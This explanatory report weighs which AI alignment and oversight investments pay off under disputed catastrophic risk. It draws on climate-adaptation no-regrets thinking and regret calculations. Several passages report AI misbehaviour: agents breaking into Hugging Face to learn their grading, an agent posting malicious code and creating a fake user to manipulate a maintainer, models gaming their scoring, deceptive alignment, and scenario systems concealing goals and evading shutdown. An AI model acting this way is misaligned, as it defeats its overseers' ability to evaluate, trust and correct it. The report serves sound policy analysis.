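# Which AI alignment investments pay off whether or not catastrophic risk is real

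## The decision and why the risk is disputed

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. AI oversight is the people, tools and rules that detect, report and correct what AI systems do. Both take money, skilled staff and computing power. The companies that build AI, the governments that regulate it and the donors who fund research on it must decide now how much to supply, while well-informed people disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Some of this spending would be worth its cost whether or not the danger is real, but some makes sense only if it is.

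In one simple alignment failure, developers trained an agent to race a boat in a computer game and gave it points for hitting targets. The agent learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets, and never headed for the finish line. Nobody meant any harm and nothing broke, but the points failed to capture what the developers wanted. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite cases of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

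The strictest form of oversight requires a person to approve every action a system takes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to turn into rubber-stamping or to lose out to cheaper, less safe arrangements. Auditing is lighter, with someone assessing the system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring tracks the system while it runs, so that people can step in when it behaves unexpectedly.

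Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI causes harm from which societies could not recover, through mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Insurers can price car accidents using decades of claims, but there is no record of past AI takeovers, and experts do not agree on how one would happen. Planners call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the outcomes are.

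### Two views of where AI is going

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is near one end of the dispute. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, its members predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. They argue that once AI systems can do AI research, they will help build better systems, which will do the research faster, and so on until the systems far exceed human ability. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the group expects this loop to begin within two to ten years. It also expects the boldest users to set the pace of adoption, especially AI companies, which can use their own latest models without anyone's permission. If the resulting systems have goals that their makers did not intend, people may be unable to correct them.

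Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI is a powerful but normal technology, like electricity and the internet. They expect its large economic effects to take decades, because firms, hospitals and courts have to rebuild their routines around a new tool and move slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they consider, and they worry more about inequality, job losses, surveillance and concentrated power. Even on this view, AI can be harmful and hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the harmful effects of chatbots that flatter their users took most observers by surprise.

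Narayanan and Kapoor agree with those more worried about catastrophe that AI capabilities will probably keep rising without limit. But they think organisations can keep even very capable systems from gaining dangerous power by restricting access, installing automatic cut-offs and granting autonomy only after a system has proved itself on less important work. In their view, a robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would never be allowed to run a factory. Critics can reply that a capable system might behave well during those early trials and badly later, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an important engineering problem and note that some of it has already appeared in leading models. People who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than any human, think the trials would give no protection against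 deception because the system could outwit its examiners. Much of the disagreement over what to fund therefore depends on how far each side trusts those trials.

Paul Christiano made one of the starkest recent statements of concern. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to be made safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, however, Christiano said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and an ordinary person or a president could no more stop them than one individual could stop the US military (Wells, 2026,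 *Driverless*). Christiano put the odds over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and at about 10% for the following year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, explains the reasoning behind the alarm, which is that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and models are learning to game the scoring.

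These numbers are the judgement of one very well-placed expert, and whether such numbers should steer spending at all is itself in dispute.

### Why new evidence has not ended the argument

In the best-known loss-of-control incident of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) reached the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they were being graded. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that AI safety researchers largely saw an alignment crisis that would worsen as agents learned to reason covertly, while cybersecurity practitioners largely saw a company that had skipped basic precautions.

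Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree with each side, and they have revised their own position. They now write that they were too confident that companies would take elementary precautions, paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a model's release, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking. They did not change their main position. The agents were bad at hiding their traces, and their misbehaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm, which is roughly what one would expect if danger grows gradually and visibly. This is a fair reading of the incidents that came to light, but those incidents are weak evidence about a system that hides its traces well.

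The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved in both directions, and a donor who had tied a budget to them would have had to rewrite it twice in a year. In December 2025 its members put superintelligence at 2034 and pushed autonomous coding back from 2027 to the early 2030s, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The following February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The group reversed direction in November, after the evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that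 AI alone had sped progress up by a factor of 1.7, which they had given less than a 4% chance even in their most aggressive model. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI.

In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think research could show whether the assumptions behind an AI catastrophe hold. They compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurement gave the answer. But they predict that the differences in worldview about AI will probably persist despite the evidence, as they have so far. Meanwhile, governments must set budgets every year, and they cannot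 simply compromise between the two views, because some defences against an uncontrollable AI could worsen the risks of AI as a normal technology, and vice versa.

### Five futures from the UK government

One way to plan without agreement is to describe several futures and ask how a policy would fare in each. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) does this for the whole of government. Its staff, working with outside experts, identified six "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal and that nobody can yet predict:

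- how capable AI becomes
- how widely developers and countries share access to it
- whether it stays controllable and how badly people misuse it
- how far people adopt it
- how many jobs it displaces
- how well countries cooperate

The office developed the method in 2023 with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gives 32 combinations. The team threw out the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office added job displacement as a sixth uncertainty and rewrote every scenario. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. For security, a 5 means that systems act as intended and stay under control, and a 1 means that they often evade control and that serious misuse is widespread.

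| Scenario for 2030 | Capability | Security | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | Progress slows; agents sometimes delete emails or fall to hijackers, with limited fallout |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | Progress slows, but freely available models spread; attacks outpace defences and rogue systems cause outages |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | AI matches most people at most mental tasks; earlier incidents have prompted shared safety standards |
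| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | Systems are generally safe but put large numbers of people out of work |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything; leading systems conceal goals picked up in training and run critical systems |

Slow progress in capabilities does not guarantee security. Open Frontier has the same slow progress as Slow Burn, but its operators still lose control of some systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown. The two futures differ mainly in who can get hold of strong models and whether defenders keep up. Expecting AI to stall is therefore not enough to show that oversight is a waste of money.

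The Government Office for Science doesn't say how likely each of the five scenarios is. It leaves out UK government action so that officials can test their own policies against each one, and it warns that the real future will mix elements of several.

### Three scenarios for sorting investments

Five futures scored on six scales give more detail than a comparison of alignment investments needs, since much of it concerns jobs and trade. From here on, this report uses three simpler scenarios, which were created for it and have no assigned probabilities.

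In the ordinary-harm scenario, AI causes familiar kinds of errors and local damage, but no catastrophe. In the severe-accident scenario, damaging AI accidents and misuse are frequent, but societies recover. In the loss-of-control scenario, highly capable AI systems act against human intentions and could do irreversible harm. Slow Burn is close to the first scenario, Open Frontier to the second, and Take-Off to the third. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy don't match any of the three as closely, because their systems mostly follow instructions, and the worst problem in Transformation Economy is unemployment, which alignment would not solve.

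*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses a similar gradation. It places 12 scenarios from the literature on a graph of severity and persistence, with economic impact as a stand-in for both, and divides them into "deviation", "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control. Its scale covers only loss of control, but the three scenarios here also have to cover plain error and deliberate misuse, because much oversight spending is aimed at those.

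AI is already causing ordinary harm, so this harm does not have to be forecast. A tool sold by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was in effect given the answer. Lawyers have filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot invented. In 2025, an untested update led Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler" for hours. The AI Futures Project cites this episode as proof that companies do not wait until their systems are safe before releasing them.

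The incidents of 2026 are closer to the severe-accident scenario. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Field recounts Christiano's example of an Anthropic agent tested by the UK AI Security Institute. During the test, the agent posted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and then created a fake user to persuade the human maintainer. Such accidents have already happened, but it is unclear how common or damaging they will become. People disagree most fiercely about the third scenario.

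### What there is to buy

The candidates for funding are a mixed lot:

- Behaviour training teaches a model to follow instructions, tell the truth and refuse harmful requests.
- Monitoring pays for software and staff that watch AI systems at work and can stop them.
- Incident reporting gives companies a duty, and a channel, to tell others when a system fails.
- Security protects models from thieves, and other computers from AI agents.
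- Research on concealed goals looks for ways to tell whether a model that behaves well under examination is pursuing something else.
- Verification technology lets outsiders check that a company or country is keeping to an agreement about AI.
- The capacity to pause consists of the legal powers, technical means and rehearsed plans for halting AI development at short notice.

The two camps have each drawn up a policy list, but they would start in different places. Kapoor and Narayanan think extra money would do more good in control, their word for security against a company's own agents, than in alignment. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause first, then an international agreement, because they think no company is on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Each choice makes sense in the future that camp expects, but a funder who doesn't know which of the three futures is coming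 has to know what every item on the list would be worth in each.

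## No-regrets and low-regrets options in climate adaptation

Climate adaptation means limiting the damage from a changing climate, for example by moving houses off flood plains or planting hardier crops. Its counterpart, mitigation, means cutting the greenhouse gas emissions that cause the change. Much like funders of AI alignment, adaptation planners have to commit money now without knowing which future they will face.

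### Building for a climate nobody can forecast

Apartment buildings in Paris typically stand for 150 years, so an architect designing one in 2000 had to allow for both current weather and that of the mid-22nd century. According to *Designing Climate Change Adaptation Policies* (Hallegatte, Lecocq and de Perthuis, 2011), a building suited to a narrow range of weather is cheaper, but its owners may have to tear it down in 2050 while it is still in good condition. One suited to a wide range lasts longer but costs much more. Dams, ports and land-use plans pose the same problem, since many of them shape a place for a century or longer.

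Engineers have usually sized projects such as dams from weather records. As the climate changes, those records are becoming less useful for predicting future weather, and climate models are not yet a good substitute. *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of Ghana, where one model showed annual rainfall rising by 20% by the end of the century and another showed it falling by 30%. An engineer who designed a dam for either forecast could get its size badly wrong.

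Averaging the models doesn't help. About half project more rain over India and half project less, so the average shows no change, which neither half predicts. Planners also can't infer probabilities from the number of models that agree, because they all rely on the same incomplete science. The 2007 sea-level estimates from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, all misrepresented the behaviour of ice, so the true uncertainty was wider than the published range.

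The result of a cost-benefit analysis can also depend on disputed assumptions. Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues estimated the benefit of protecting New Orleans against the strongest class of hurricane. Their starting assumptions gave a benefit of $1.3 billion or $6 billion, depending on how heavily they discounted the future, which was clearly too little to justify a construction cost of about $20 billion. When they varied their assumptions about hurricane frequency, indirect damage, side effects and the extra weight given to losses that fall on the poor, the benefit ranged from $0.6 billion to $140 billion. People who disagree about those assumptions can't resolve their disagreement by redoing the calculation, but they might still agree on a project that is worth its cost whichever of them is right.

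### Competing definitions

"No regrets" entered climate policy through mitigation, where it described measures, such as energy efficiency, that both cut emissions and save money. Adaptation planners adopted the term and gave it several meanings. *Early Value-for-Money Adaptation* (Watkiss, Hunt and Savage, 2014), a report for the UK's aid ministry, gives the IPCC's version. Coastal Wiki's *No-regret measures* and ClimateXChange's *Examples of 'no-regret', 'low-regret' and 'win-win' adaptation actions*, a brief for the Scottish government, word it differently.

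| Term | Test | Source |
|---|---|---|
| No-regrets | Benefits exceed costs in every plausible future | Coastal Wiki |
| No-regrets | There is a net benefit with or without human-caused climate change | IPCC, in Watkiss and colleagues |
| No-regrets | The side benefits alone justify the measure | Hallegatte, Lecocq and de Perthuis |
| No-regrets | It is cost-effective now and in a range of future climates, without hard trade-offs against other policy goals | ClimateXChange |
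| Low-regrets | Costs are low next to the large benefits if the projected change happens, but may exceed the benefits if it doesn't | Coastal Wiki |
| Win-win | It helps with adaptation and also serves other social, economic or environmental goals | ClimateXChange |

"Low regrets" is the loosest of these terms, and Watkiss and colleagues found four uses of it in the literature. Some writers mean a no-regrets measure with hidden costs, and others mean a measure that is probably worth taking today but whose benefits are hard to price. The term can also mean a cheap precaution that helps only if the climate changes, or any design that is flexible or works tolerably in many climates. A budget officer would want to know which meaning is intended, because the precaution may never be needed and a flexible design can be expensive.

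Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues class sea walls in many coastal cities as no-regrets, because storm surges at the current sea level already justify the cost and a higher sea would only make the walls more valuable. The same walls can fail to meet the Coastal Wiki definition, because people who feel safe behind them may build more houses there. A flood that gets over a wall then destroys more than it would have otherwise. Comparing costs and benefits at today's sea level, with today's houses, leaves out this extra damage. Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their New Orleans example, where they reckon that such side effects could easily halve or double the benefits.

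Here, net benefit means what an investment yields in a given scenario minus what it costs, compared with not making it. A no-regrets investment has a positive net benefit in every scenario considered. A low-regrets investment loses little in some scenarios and gains much in others. An analyst can make almost any investment qualify as no-regrets by leaving out unfavorable scenarios.

### Hallegatte's five strategies

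The economist Stéphane Hallegatte, who co-wrote both World Bank papers above, had earlier argued that infrastructure should cope with many climates instead of being ideal for one. Hallegatte's *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2009) examines five ways to achieve this. Most of the examples come from the later papers and talks.

Repairing leaks in water pipes is the standard example of a no-regrets option. It saves water in any climate, and the savings are worth more if droughts become common. Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues report that leak repair is almost always a very good investment in cost-benefit analyses. They also cite limits on building in flood-prone parts of Louisiana and Florida, which would reduce losses from storms that already occur.

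Reversible and flexible strategies limit the losses from being wrong. If a city refuses permission to build on land that might flood, it can grant permission almost immediately once the land proves safe. If it allows building and the land proves dangerous, it must either defend the houses or move the people, and both are expensive. Refusing permission still means giving up profitable development in the meantime. Economists call the value of keeping a later choice open "option value".

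Waiting is often less flexible than it looks. According to Deep South Challenge's *Simplified real options analysis for climate change adaptation* (2024), a government that waits can eventually invest the right amount, but society goes without the protection until then. Delay can also close off options. In the slides for a 2010 talk, *Adaptation, Uncertainty, and Climate Change*, Hallegatte compared two plans for Paris, whose future climate might resemble that of Bordeaux or the much hotter Córdoba. Under the modest plan, the city would install air conditioning for vulnerable people and wait until 2025 for better information. This would work well enough if Paris became like Bordeaux. If it became like Córdoba, everyone would need air conditioning, and the city would face high energy bills and expensive rebuilding. Under the ambitious plan, the city would change its layout and building rules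 immediately, which would keep it comfortable in both climates but waste money in the milder one. Each plan therefore leaves some regret, meaning that the other plan would have been better in one of the two futures.

Big single projects are the least flexible. Managers in California spent $120 million on the first phase of expanding the Los Vaqueros reservoir as a defence against drought. They dropped the plan when the estimate for the next phase approached $1.6 billion and new rules to protect fish reduced the available water, according to Inside Climate News' *California Water Experts Prepare for Climate Whiplash*. An expert who had reviewed the state's storage projects had considered this one the most likely to succeed.

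Safety margins suit projects that are hard to change later. Water managers in Copenhagen size new drains for 70% more runoff than they see today, partly to serve a growing population and partly in case heavy rain becomes more common. They couldn't calculate the figure precisely, but they think it covers almost any change likely this century. Choosing a bigger pipe at the design stage adds little to the cost, whereas digging up the streets later to replace a small one would be very expensive.

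"Soft" strategies rely on institutions and money rather than construction. A coastal city can set up early warnings, evacuation plans and insurance instead of building a sea wall, and it can revise all three every year. Watkiss and colleagues report that forecasting and early-warning services return at least four times their cost in current benefits. They caution that soft measures can't always replace hard ones.

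The remaining strategy is to shorten the commitment. Foresters can't add a safety margin to a tree or change its species halfway through its life, so some have switched to species they can harvest sooner. In an area that may start to flood, it can make sense to build cheaper, shorter-lived houses instead of ones meant to last a century. The owners get a worse house but can reconsider sooner. Of the five strategies, only the no-regrets ones have to be worthwhile in every future. The others usually cost something, but they make up for it by reducing the cost of mistakes.

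### The adaptation gap

Many no-regrets measures exist because protection against today's weather is already too low. Hallegatte, Lecocq and de Perthuis call this shortfall the adaptation gap and distinguish it from adaptation in the strict sense. Suppose a town has a one-metre sea wall, today's storms would justify a two-metre wall, and sea-level rise would justify three metres. Raising the wall to two metres closes the gap and is worthwhile whatever the climate does. The third metre is strict adaptation, worthwhile only if the sea rises.

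In Hallegatte's slides, Copenhagen would need to spend more on flood defences only if the sea rises, while Mumbai would benefit from better protection already. For Copenhagen, Hallegatte assumed existing defences of 180 cm and calculated that half a metre of sea-level rise would require 233 cm to keep losses at their current level. Mumbai is so poorly protected now that measures against flooding could bring direct losses from a once-in-a-century flood below their current level, even with a changed climate.

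The gap is large in poor countries. Disasters cost low-income countries about 0.3% of GDP a year on average, according to IPCC figures that Watkiss and colleagues cite. Their own case studies, which also cover ordinary swings in the weather, put flood damage in Nepal at about 1.5% of GDP a year, and flood and drought damage in Kenya at about 2%. One review they cite found that disaster risk management returned about four times its cost on average, and about five times for floods. But not all of the damage is worth preventing, because each extra increase in flood protection costs more than the last, and insurance can be cheaper for rare events.

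No-regrets measures are worthwhile whatever the climate does, so a climate fund may finance some that would have happened without it. Watkiss and colleagues describe a strategy for Ethiopian agriculture that identified 41 promising options. When the analysts checked the agriculture ministry's plans, they found about 38 of them already there. But Hallegatte (2008) argues in *A note on including climate change adaptation in an international scheme* that refusing to fund anything with other benefits would exclude sewers, which protect health in any climate and also reduce the harm from heavy rain, and would favour projects with no benefit until the climate changes. The Ethiopian analysts did better by finding out what the ministry already planned and then looking for omissions.

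### Why worthwhile measures go undone

Suspicion is reasonable when a measure supposedly pays for itself but nobody has carried it out, because supporters sometimes leave out costs. Watkiss and colleagues point out that farming methods that conserve soil and water can take land out of production and require extra labour at the start. Many of the benefits are to health or the environment and don't help a farmer repay a loan, so a farmer who turns such a scheme down may be making a sound financial decision.

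Other measures are worthwhile for society as a whole but still don't get done. Watkiss and colleagues list barriers such as poor access to finance, lack of information, wariness of new techniques, and transaction costs (the time and money it takes to arrange a deal). Hallegatte, Lecocq and de Perthuis add split incentives, where one party decides and another pays. A developer can profit from building on a flood plain while the town pays to rehouse people after a flood. Engineers may also follow the official standards, so nothing changes until somebody rewrites them. Hallegatte suggests that in Mumbai, where about half the population lives in slums, the people most at risk may have too little political and economic influence to get protection.

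More money would remove only some of these obstacles. Hallegatte reported in a 2008 note that rich and poor countries alike leave many risk-reduction projects undone even when the benefits far exceed the costs. Guidance alone also does little. The UK Treasury issued guidance on climate risk for public projects in 2009, but few infrastructure appraisals used it, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Outcomes Infrastructure Investment case study* (2019). The international development banks, by contrast, made climate checks a routine part of their financing, and in 2017 they spent $7.4 billion on climate-resilient investments. Some AI safety work that would pay for itself goes undone for similar reasons.

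### Acting now and planning for later

An adaptation strategy needs more than a list of no-regrets measures. Watkiss and colleagues warn that planners who fix only today's problems may make later ones worse, for instance by encouraging people to stay in places that will become uninhabitable. They recommend a portfolio with three parts, all starting now.

The largest share of immediate spending goes to closing the adaptation gap, with measures such as soil conservation and flood warnings. Planners also build low-cost resilience into projects that will last long enough to face a different climate. They have to be selective, because protecting every project against every possible climate would waste a great deal of money. A new road surface, for example, may last only 15 years, so there is no point in designing it for 2050. Watkiss and colleagues would concentrate on hospitals, water plants,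 key bridges and decisions that nobody can undo, such as where a city expands.

The rest of the portfolio prepares for large, distant and uncertain risks. Early spending goes to monitoring, research and planning, and major construction waits until evidence shows it is needed. Coffee is Ethiopia's main export, for example, and rising temperatures could make many of its growing areas unsuitable, perhaps within a few decades or perhaps only after 2060. The Ethiopian plan starts with monitoring yields and quality and planting shade trees to help existing plantations. It also starts breeding heat-resistant coffee immediately, because a new strain can take up to 25 years to develop. Growers can adopt the new strains or move to new areas if temperatures rise quickly, and the cheaper measures should be enough if they rise slowly.

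The breeding programme may never be needed, so it is not strictly a no-regrets investment. Watkiss and colleagues justify such spending by the value of information, which is how much better people do when they can learn before deciding than when they can't. Watkiss (2015) reports that planners across the field have moved towards this phased approach, but the evidence that it pays is uneven. Evidence on Demand (2015), a review of returns on adaptation spending, notes that the case is weaker for training and institution-building, whose effects are indirect, and that recent studies may give more realistic, though still positive, estimates of returns in general.

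### What carries over to AI

Several parts of this approach transfer well to AI. AI has a similar gap, since systems already cause errors that better testing and oversight would prevent. Some safeguards cost a company much less to include when it designs a system than to add afterwards. Research that takes many years may have to start before anyone knows whether it will be needed, as with the coffee, although an AI funder may have only a few years.

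The evidence behind the climate examples does not carry over to AI. Climate planners have long weather records and models based on physics. They may not know whether Ghana will get wetter or drier, but they know to worry about rainfall and can measure it every year. Funders worried about losing control of AI have no comparable records or models, so their list of possible futures is largely guesswork. The claim that an investment pays off "in every plausible future" is therefore weaker for AI than for a water pipe. The fourfold return on disaster management comes from familiar hazards, so it cannot be used to estimate the return on AI oversight.

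The climate also doesn't respond strategically to defences, whereas hackers look for weak points, and AI systems like the agents that broke into Hugging Face may do the same. A margin of 70% is reassuring against heavy rain in Copenhagen, but it may give little protection against an opponent that can study the safeguard and go around it. The closest climate parallel is a sea wall that encourages people to build new houses behind it, which undoes some of its benefit.

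The benefits of adaptation also tend to be local. Hallegatte, Lecocq and de Perthuis observe that a stronger roof protects the people under it, whereas lower emissions benefit everyone, including those who did nothing to cut them. AI oversight can have either kind of benefit. A company that stops its agents from deleting customers' files gets most of the benefit itself, so it has a reason to pay. Preventing a loss of control would be more like cutting emissions, so each company would be tempted to leave the expense to the others.

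## Calculating regret for alignment investments

An investment counts as no-regrets if it beats doing nothing in every scenario. But a funder who turns it down will normally spend the money on something else, and in some futures the alternative would have been worth far more. A funder who makes a no-regrets investment can therefore still have very large regret in those futures.

### Net benefit and regret

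Write V(a, s) for the net benefit of action a in scenario s. Doing nothing is the baseline, so it scores zero in every scenario. The regret of action a in scenario s is:

R(a, s) = [max over b of V(b, s)] − V(a, s)

Here b runs over every option the funder has. Regret is the net benefit of the best option for that scenario minus the net benefit of the option the funder chose. It is zero for the best option and positive for anything worse. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the idea in 1951.

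Suppose a funder can pay for one of four things or keep the money. Reliability training aims to reduce everyday mistakes in AI behaviour, so it is useful in every scenario. Monitoring is worth a little if AI causes only ordinary harm, and more if accidents are worse. Research on concealed goals loses a small sum in the ordinary-harm scenario but is very valuable in the third scenario, where AI systems start working against people. A pause in AI development gives up useful products in the two milder scenarios but is the best option in the third. The figures are illustrative and could be in millions of dollars, but nobody has measured the real ones.

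| Net benefit | Ordinary harm | Severe accident | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability training | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Monitoring | 5 | 50 | 90 |
| Research on concealed goals | −8 | 0 | 490 |
| Pause | −200 | −150 | 800 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best available results are 30, 50 and 800. Subtracting each entry from the best in its column gives the regrets.

| Regret | Ordinary harm | Severe accident | Loss of control | Largest |
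|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability training | 0 | 10 | 770 | 770 |
| Monitoring | 25 | 0 | 710 | 710 |
| Research on concealed goals | 38 | 50 | 310 | 310 |
| Pause | 230 | 200 | 0 | 230 |
| Nothing | 30 | 50 | 800 | 800 |

Reliability training and monitoring are both no-regrets investments, since their net benefits are positive in every scenario. Yet their largest regrets are 770 and 710, which is hardly better than doing nothing. The research loses money in one scenario and the pause loses a great deal in two, but their largest regrets are much lower, at 310 and 230. "No losses" would be a more accurate name than "no regrets", because the test checks only whether an investment has a positive net benefit in every scenario.

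The test rules out only one option, doing nothing. Reliability training and monitoring each beat it in all three scenarios, so the funder would regret keeping the money whichever one occurred. Decision theorists would therefore call doing nothing a dominated option. *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (Manski, 2008) argues that when nobody knows the probabilities, avoiding dominated options is the only advice that everyone should accept. The funder needs another rule to choose among the remaining four options.

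### Three rules, three answers

Under maximin, the funder chooses the option with the highest worst-case net benefit. That is reliability training, which never yields less than 30. Under minimax regret, the funder chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is the pause. Both rules appeal to cautious people, but they select options at opposite ends of the table because maximin protects against losing money, while minimax regret protects against missing a much better option.

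The maximin choice also depends on whether the funder counts improvements or total outcomes. Suppose that, without any of these measures, the world would lose 100 in the severe-accident scenario and 1,000 in the loss-of-control scenario. If the funder counts total outcomes, reliability training leaves a loss of 970 in its worst case and the pause leaves a loss of 250, so the pause becomes the maximin choice. The regrets don't change, because within each scenario the background loss is the same for every option and cancels out.

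If every option does badly in some disaster scenario, a rule based on total costs can let that scenario determine the whole decision, even when the options hardly differ there. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as one reason planners like regret. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe this focus on the worst state, however bad it is, as a central objection to maximin. Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options, and costs drawn between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst regret gave a slightly lower average cost (0.329) than minimising the worst cost (0.343).

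Satisficing means setting minimum standards and accepting any option that meets them. A funder might refuse to lose more than 10 in any scenario and insist on gaining at least 400 if control is lost. Only the research meets both standards. The no-regrets test is a satisficing rule that requires a payoff above zero in every scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor set a similar standard in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where they ask policymakers to prefer measures that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Read strictly, their standard would exclude the research because it can lose 8. A less strict funder would accept that loss as a small insurance premium, which is why a low-regrets category is useful. Satisficing makes disagreements over standards visible, but it doesn't settle what the standards should be.

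### How fragile the answer is

In Britain, National Grid has included minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", in its yearly decisions about which parts of the electricity network to reinforce. Anderson and Zachary explain that the method appeals to planners because they needn't put probabilities on the future, and because a fixed procedure protects them from suspicion of favouring particular firms. But planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary handful of scenarios.

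The example has this problem. Deleting the severe-accident column leaves every option's largest regret unchanged, so that scenario has no influence on the choice. But the choice depends heavily on the loss-of-control column. If the pause's net benefit there fell from 800 to 700, the research would become the minimax-regret choice, with a largest regret of 210 against 230. Few people would claim to know the value of a pause to within an eighth. One remedy is to test the options in thousands of simulated futures instead of three, as analysts do in robust decision making.

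Very large stakes cause a different problem for both minimax regret and expected-value calculations. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some people assign extinction an almost unlimited negative value because it would also prevent all future lives, and that expected-value calculations then make preventing it everyone's top priority, however improbable it is. If the pause were worth 80,000 in the loss-of-control scenario, every other option would have a regret of more than 79,000 there, and minimax regret would require the funder to pause. The rule is more extreme than an expected-value calculation, which would multiply the 80,000 by the probability of that scenario.

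Funders also usually support several projects, and the worst regret for a portfolio isn't always the sum of the worst regrets for each project. Anderson and Zachary give an example with two identical projects and two scenarios. Carrying out a project costs 3 in the first scenario and nothing in the second, while leaving it undone costs nothing in the first and 4 in the second. Each project is worth doing when judged separately, because a worst regret of 3 is better than 4. But when the projects are judged together, the worst regret is 8 for doing neither, 6 for doing both and 4 for doing just one, so doing one is best. A foundation that uses this rule to assess its grants one at a time can therefore choose a portfolio that it would reject if it assessed them together.

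### Break-even probabilities

A funder can bring probability into the decision without first agreeing on a number. The break-even probability is the probability of the severe scenario above which an investment is worth more than a stated alternative. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out the severe-accident scenario and let p be the probability of the loss-of-control scenario, so that the ordinary-harm scenario has probability 1 − p. The expected net benefit of the research, meaning its average weighted by probability, is:

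−8(1 − p) + 490p = 498p − 8

Doing nothing is worth zero, so the research beats it when 498p is greater than 8, or when p is above 1.6%. Reliability training is worth 30 in both scenarios, so the research beats it only when 498p is greater than 38, or when p is above 7.6%.

The threshold has risen almost fivefold because the alternative has changed, although the research costs no more than before and works just as well. In an ordinary-harm world, a funder who chooses the research loses 8 directly and also gives up the 30 that reliability training would have brought. That 30 is an opportunity cost, and it makes up nearly four fifths of the total. A grant proposal that quotes only the 1.6% threshold leaves out most of what the research costs. In practice, it is harder to establish how much other work safety research displaces than in this example, where the 30 is given.

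The same method gives the break-even value of p for any pair of options. It divides what the funder gives up in the mild scenario by that amount plus what the funder gains in the severe one. For the research against reliability training, this is 38 / (38 + 460), or 7.6%. The pause beats doing nothing above 20%, but it beats the research only above 38%. A funder who maximises expected value would therefore buy reliability training if p is below 7.6%, the research if p is between 7.6% and 38%, and the pause if p is above 38%.

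Monitoring never ranks first in this calculation, but only because the calculation omits severe accidents, the scenario where monitoring does best. With an 80% chance of severe accidents, a 5% chance of loss of control and a 15% chance of ordinary harm, monitoring is worth 45 on average, reliability training 38 and the research 23. The omission has less effect on the comparison between the research and reliability training. Even a 50% chance of severe accidents raises the loss-of-control probability above which the research beats reliability training only from 7.6% to 7.8%.

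### When an unwanted option changes the choice

Suppose the funder is a company that could also drop its safety checks and release a product early. Releasing early without the checks is worth 150 in the ordinary-harm scenario, −100 in the severe-accident scenario and −300 in the loss-of-control scenario. Its largest regret is 1,100, the worst of any option, so a company following minimax regret would never choose it. Maximin rules it out too, although a company certain of the ordinary-harm scenario would want it.

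Adding this option to the list changes the decision even though the company won't choose it. The best result in the ordinary-harm scenario is now 150 instead of 30, which raises the pause's regret there from 230 to 350. The research's regret also rises in that scenario, but its largest regret is still 310, in the loss-of-control scenario. Because 310 is less than 350, the company should now fund the research instead of pausing.

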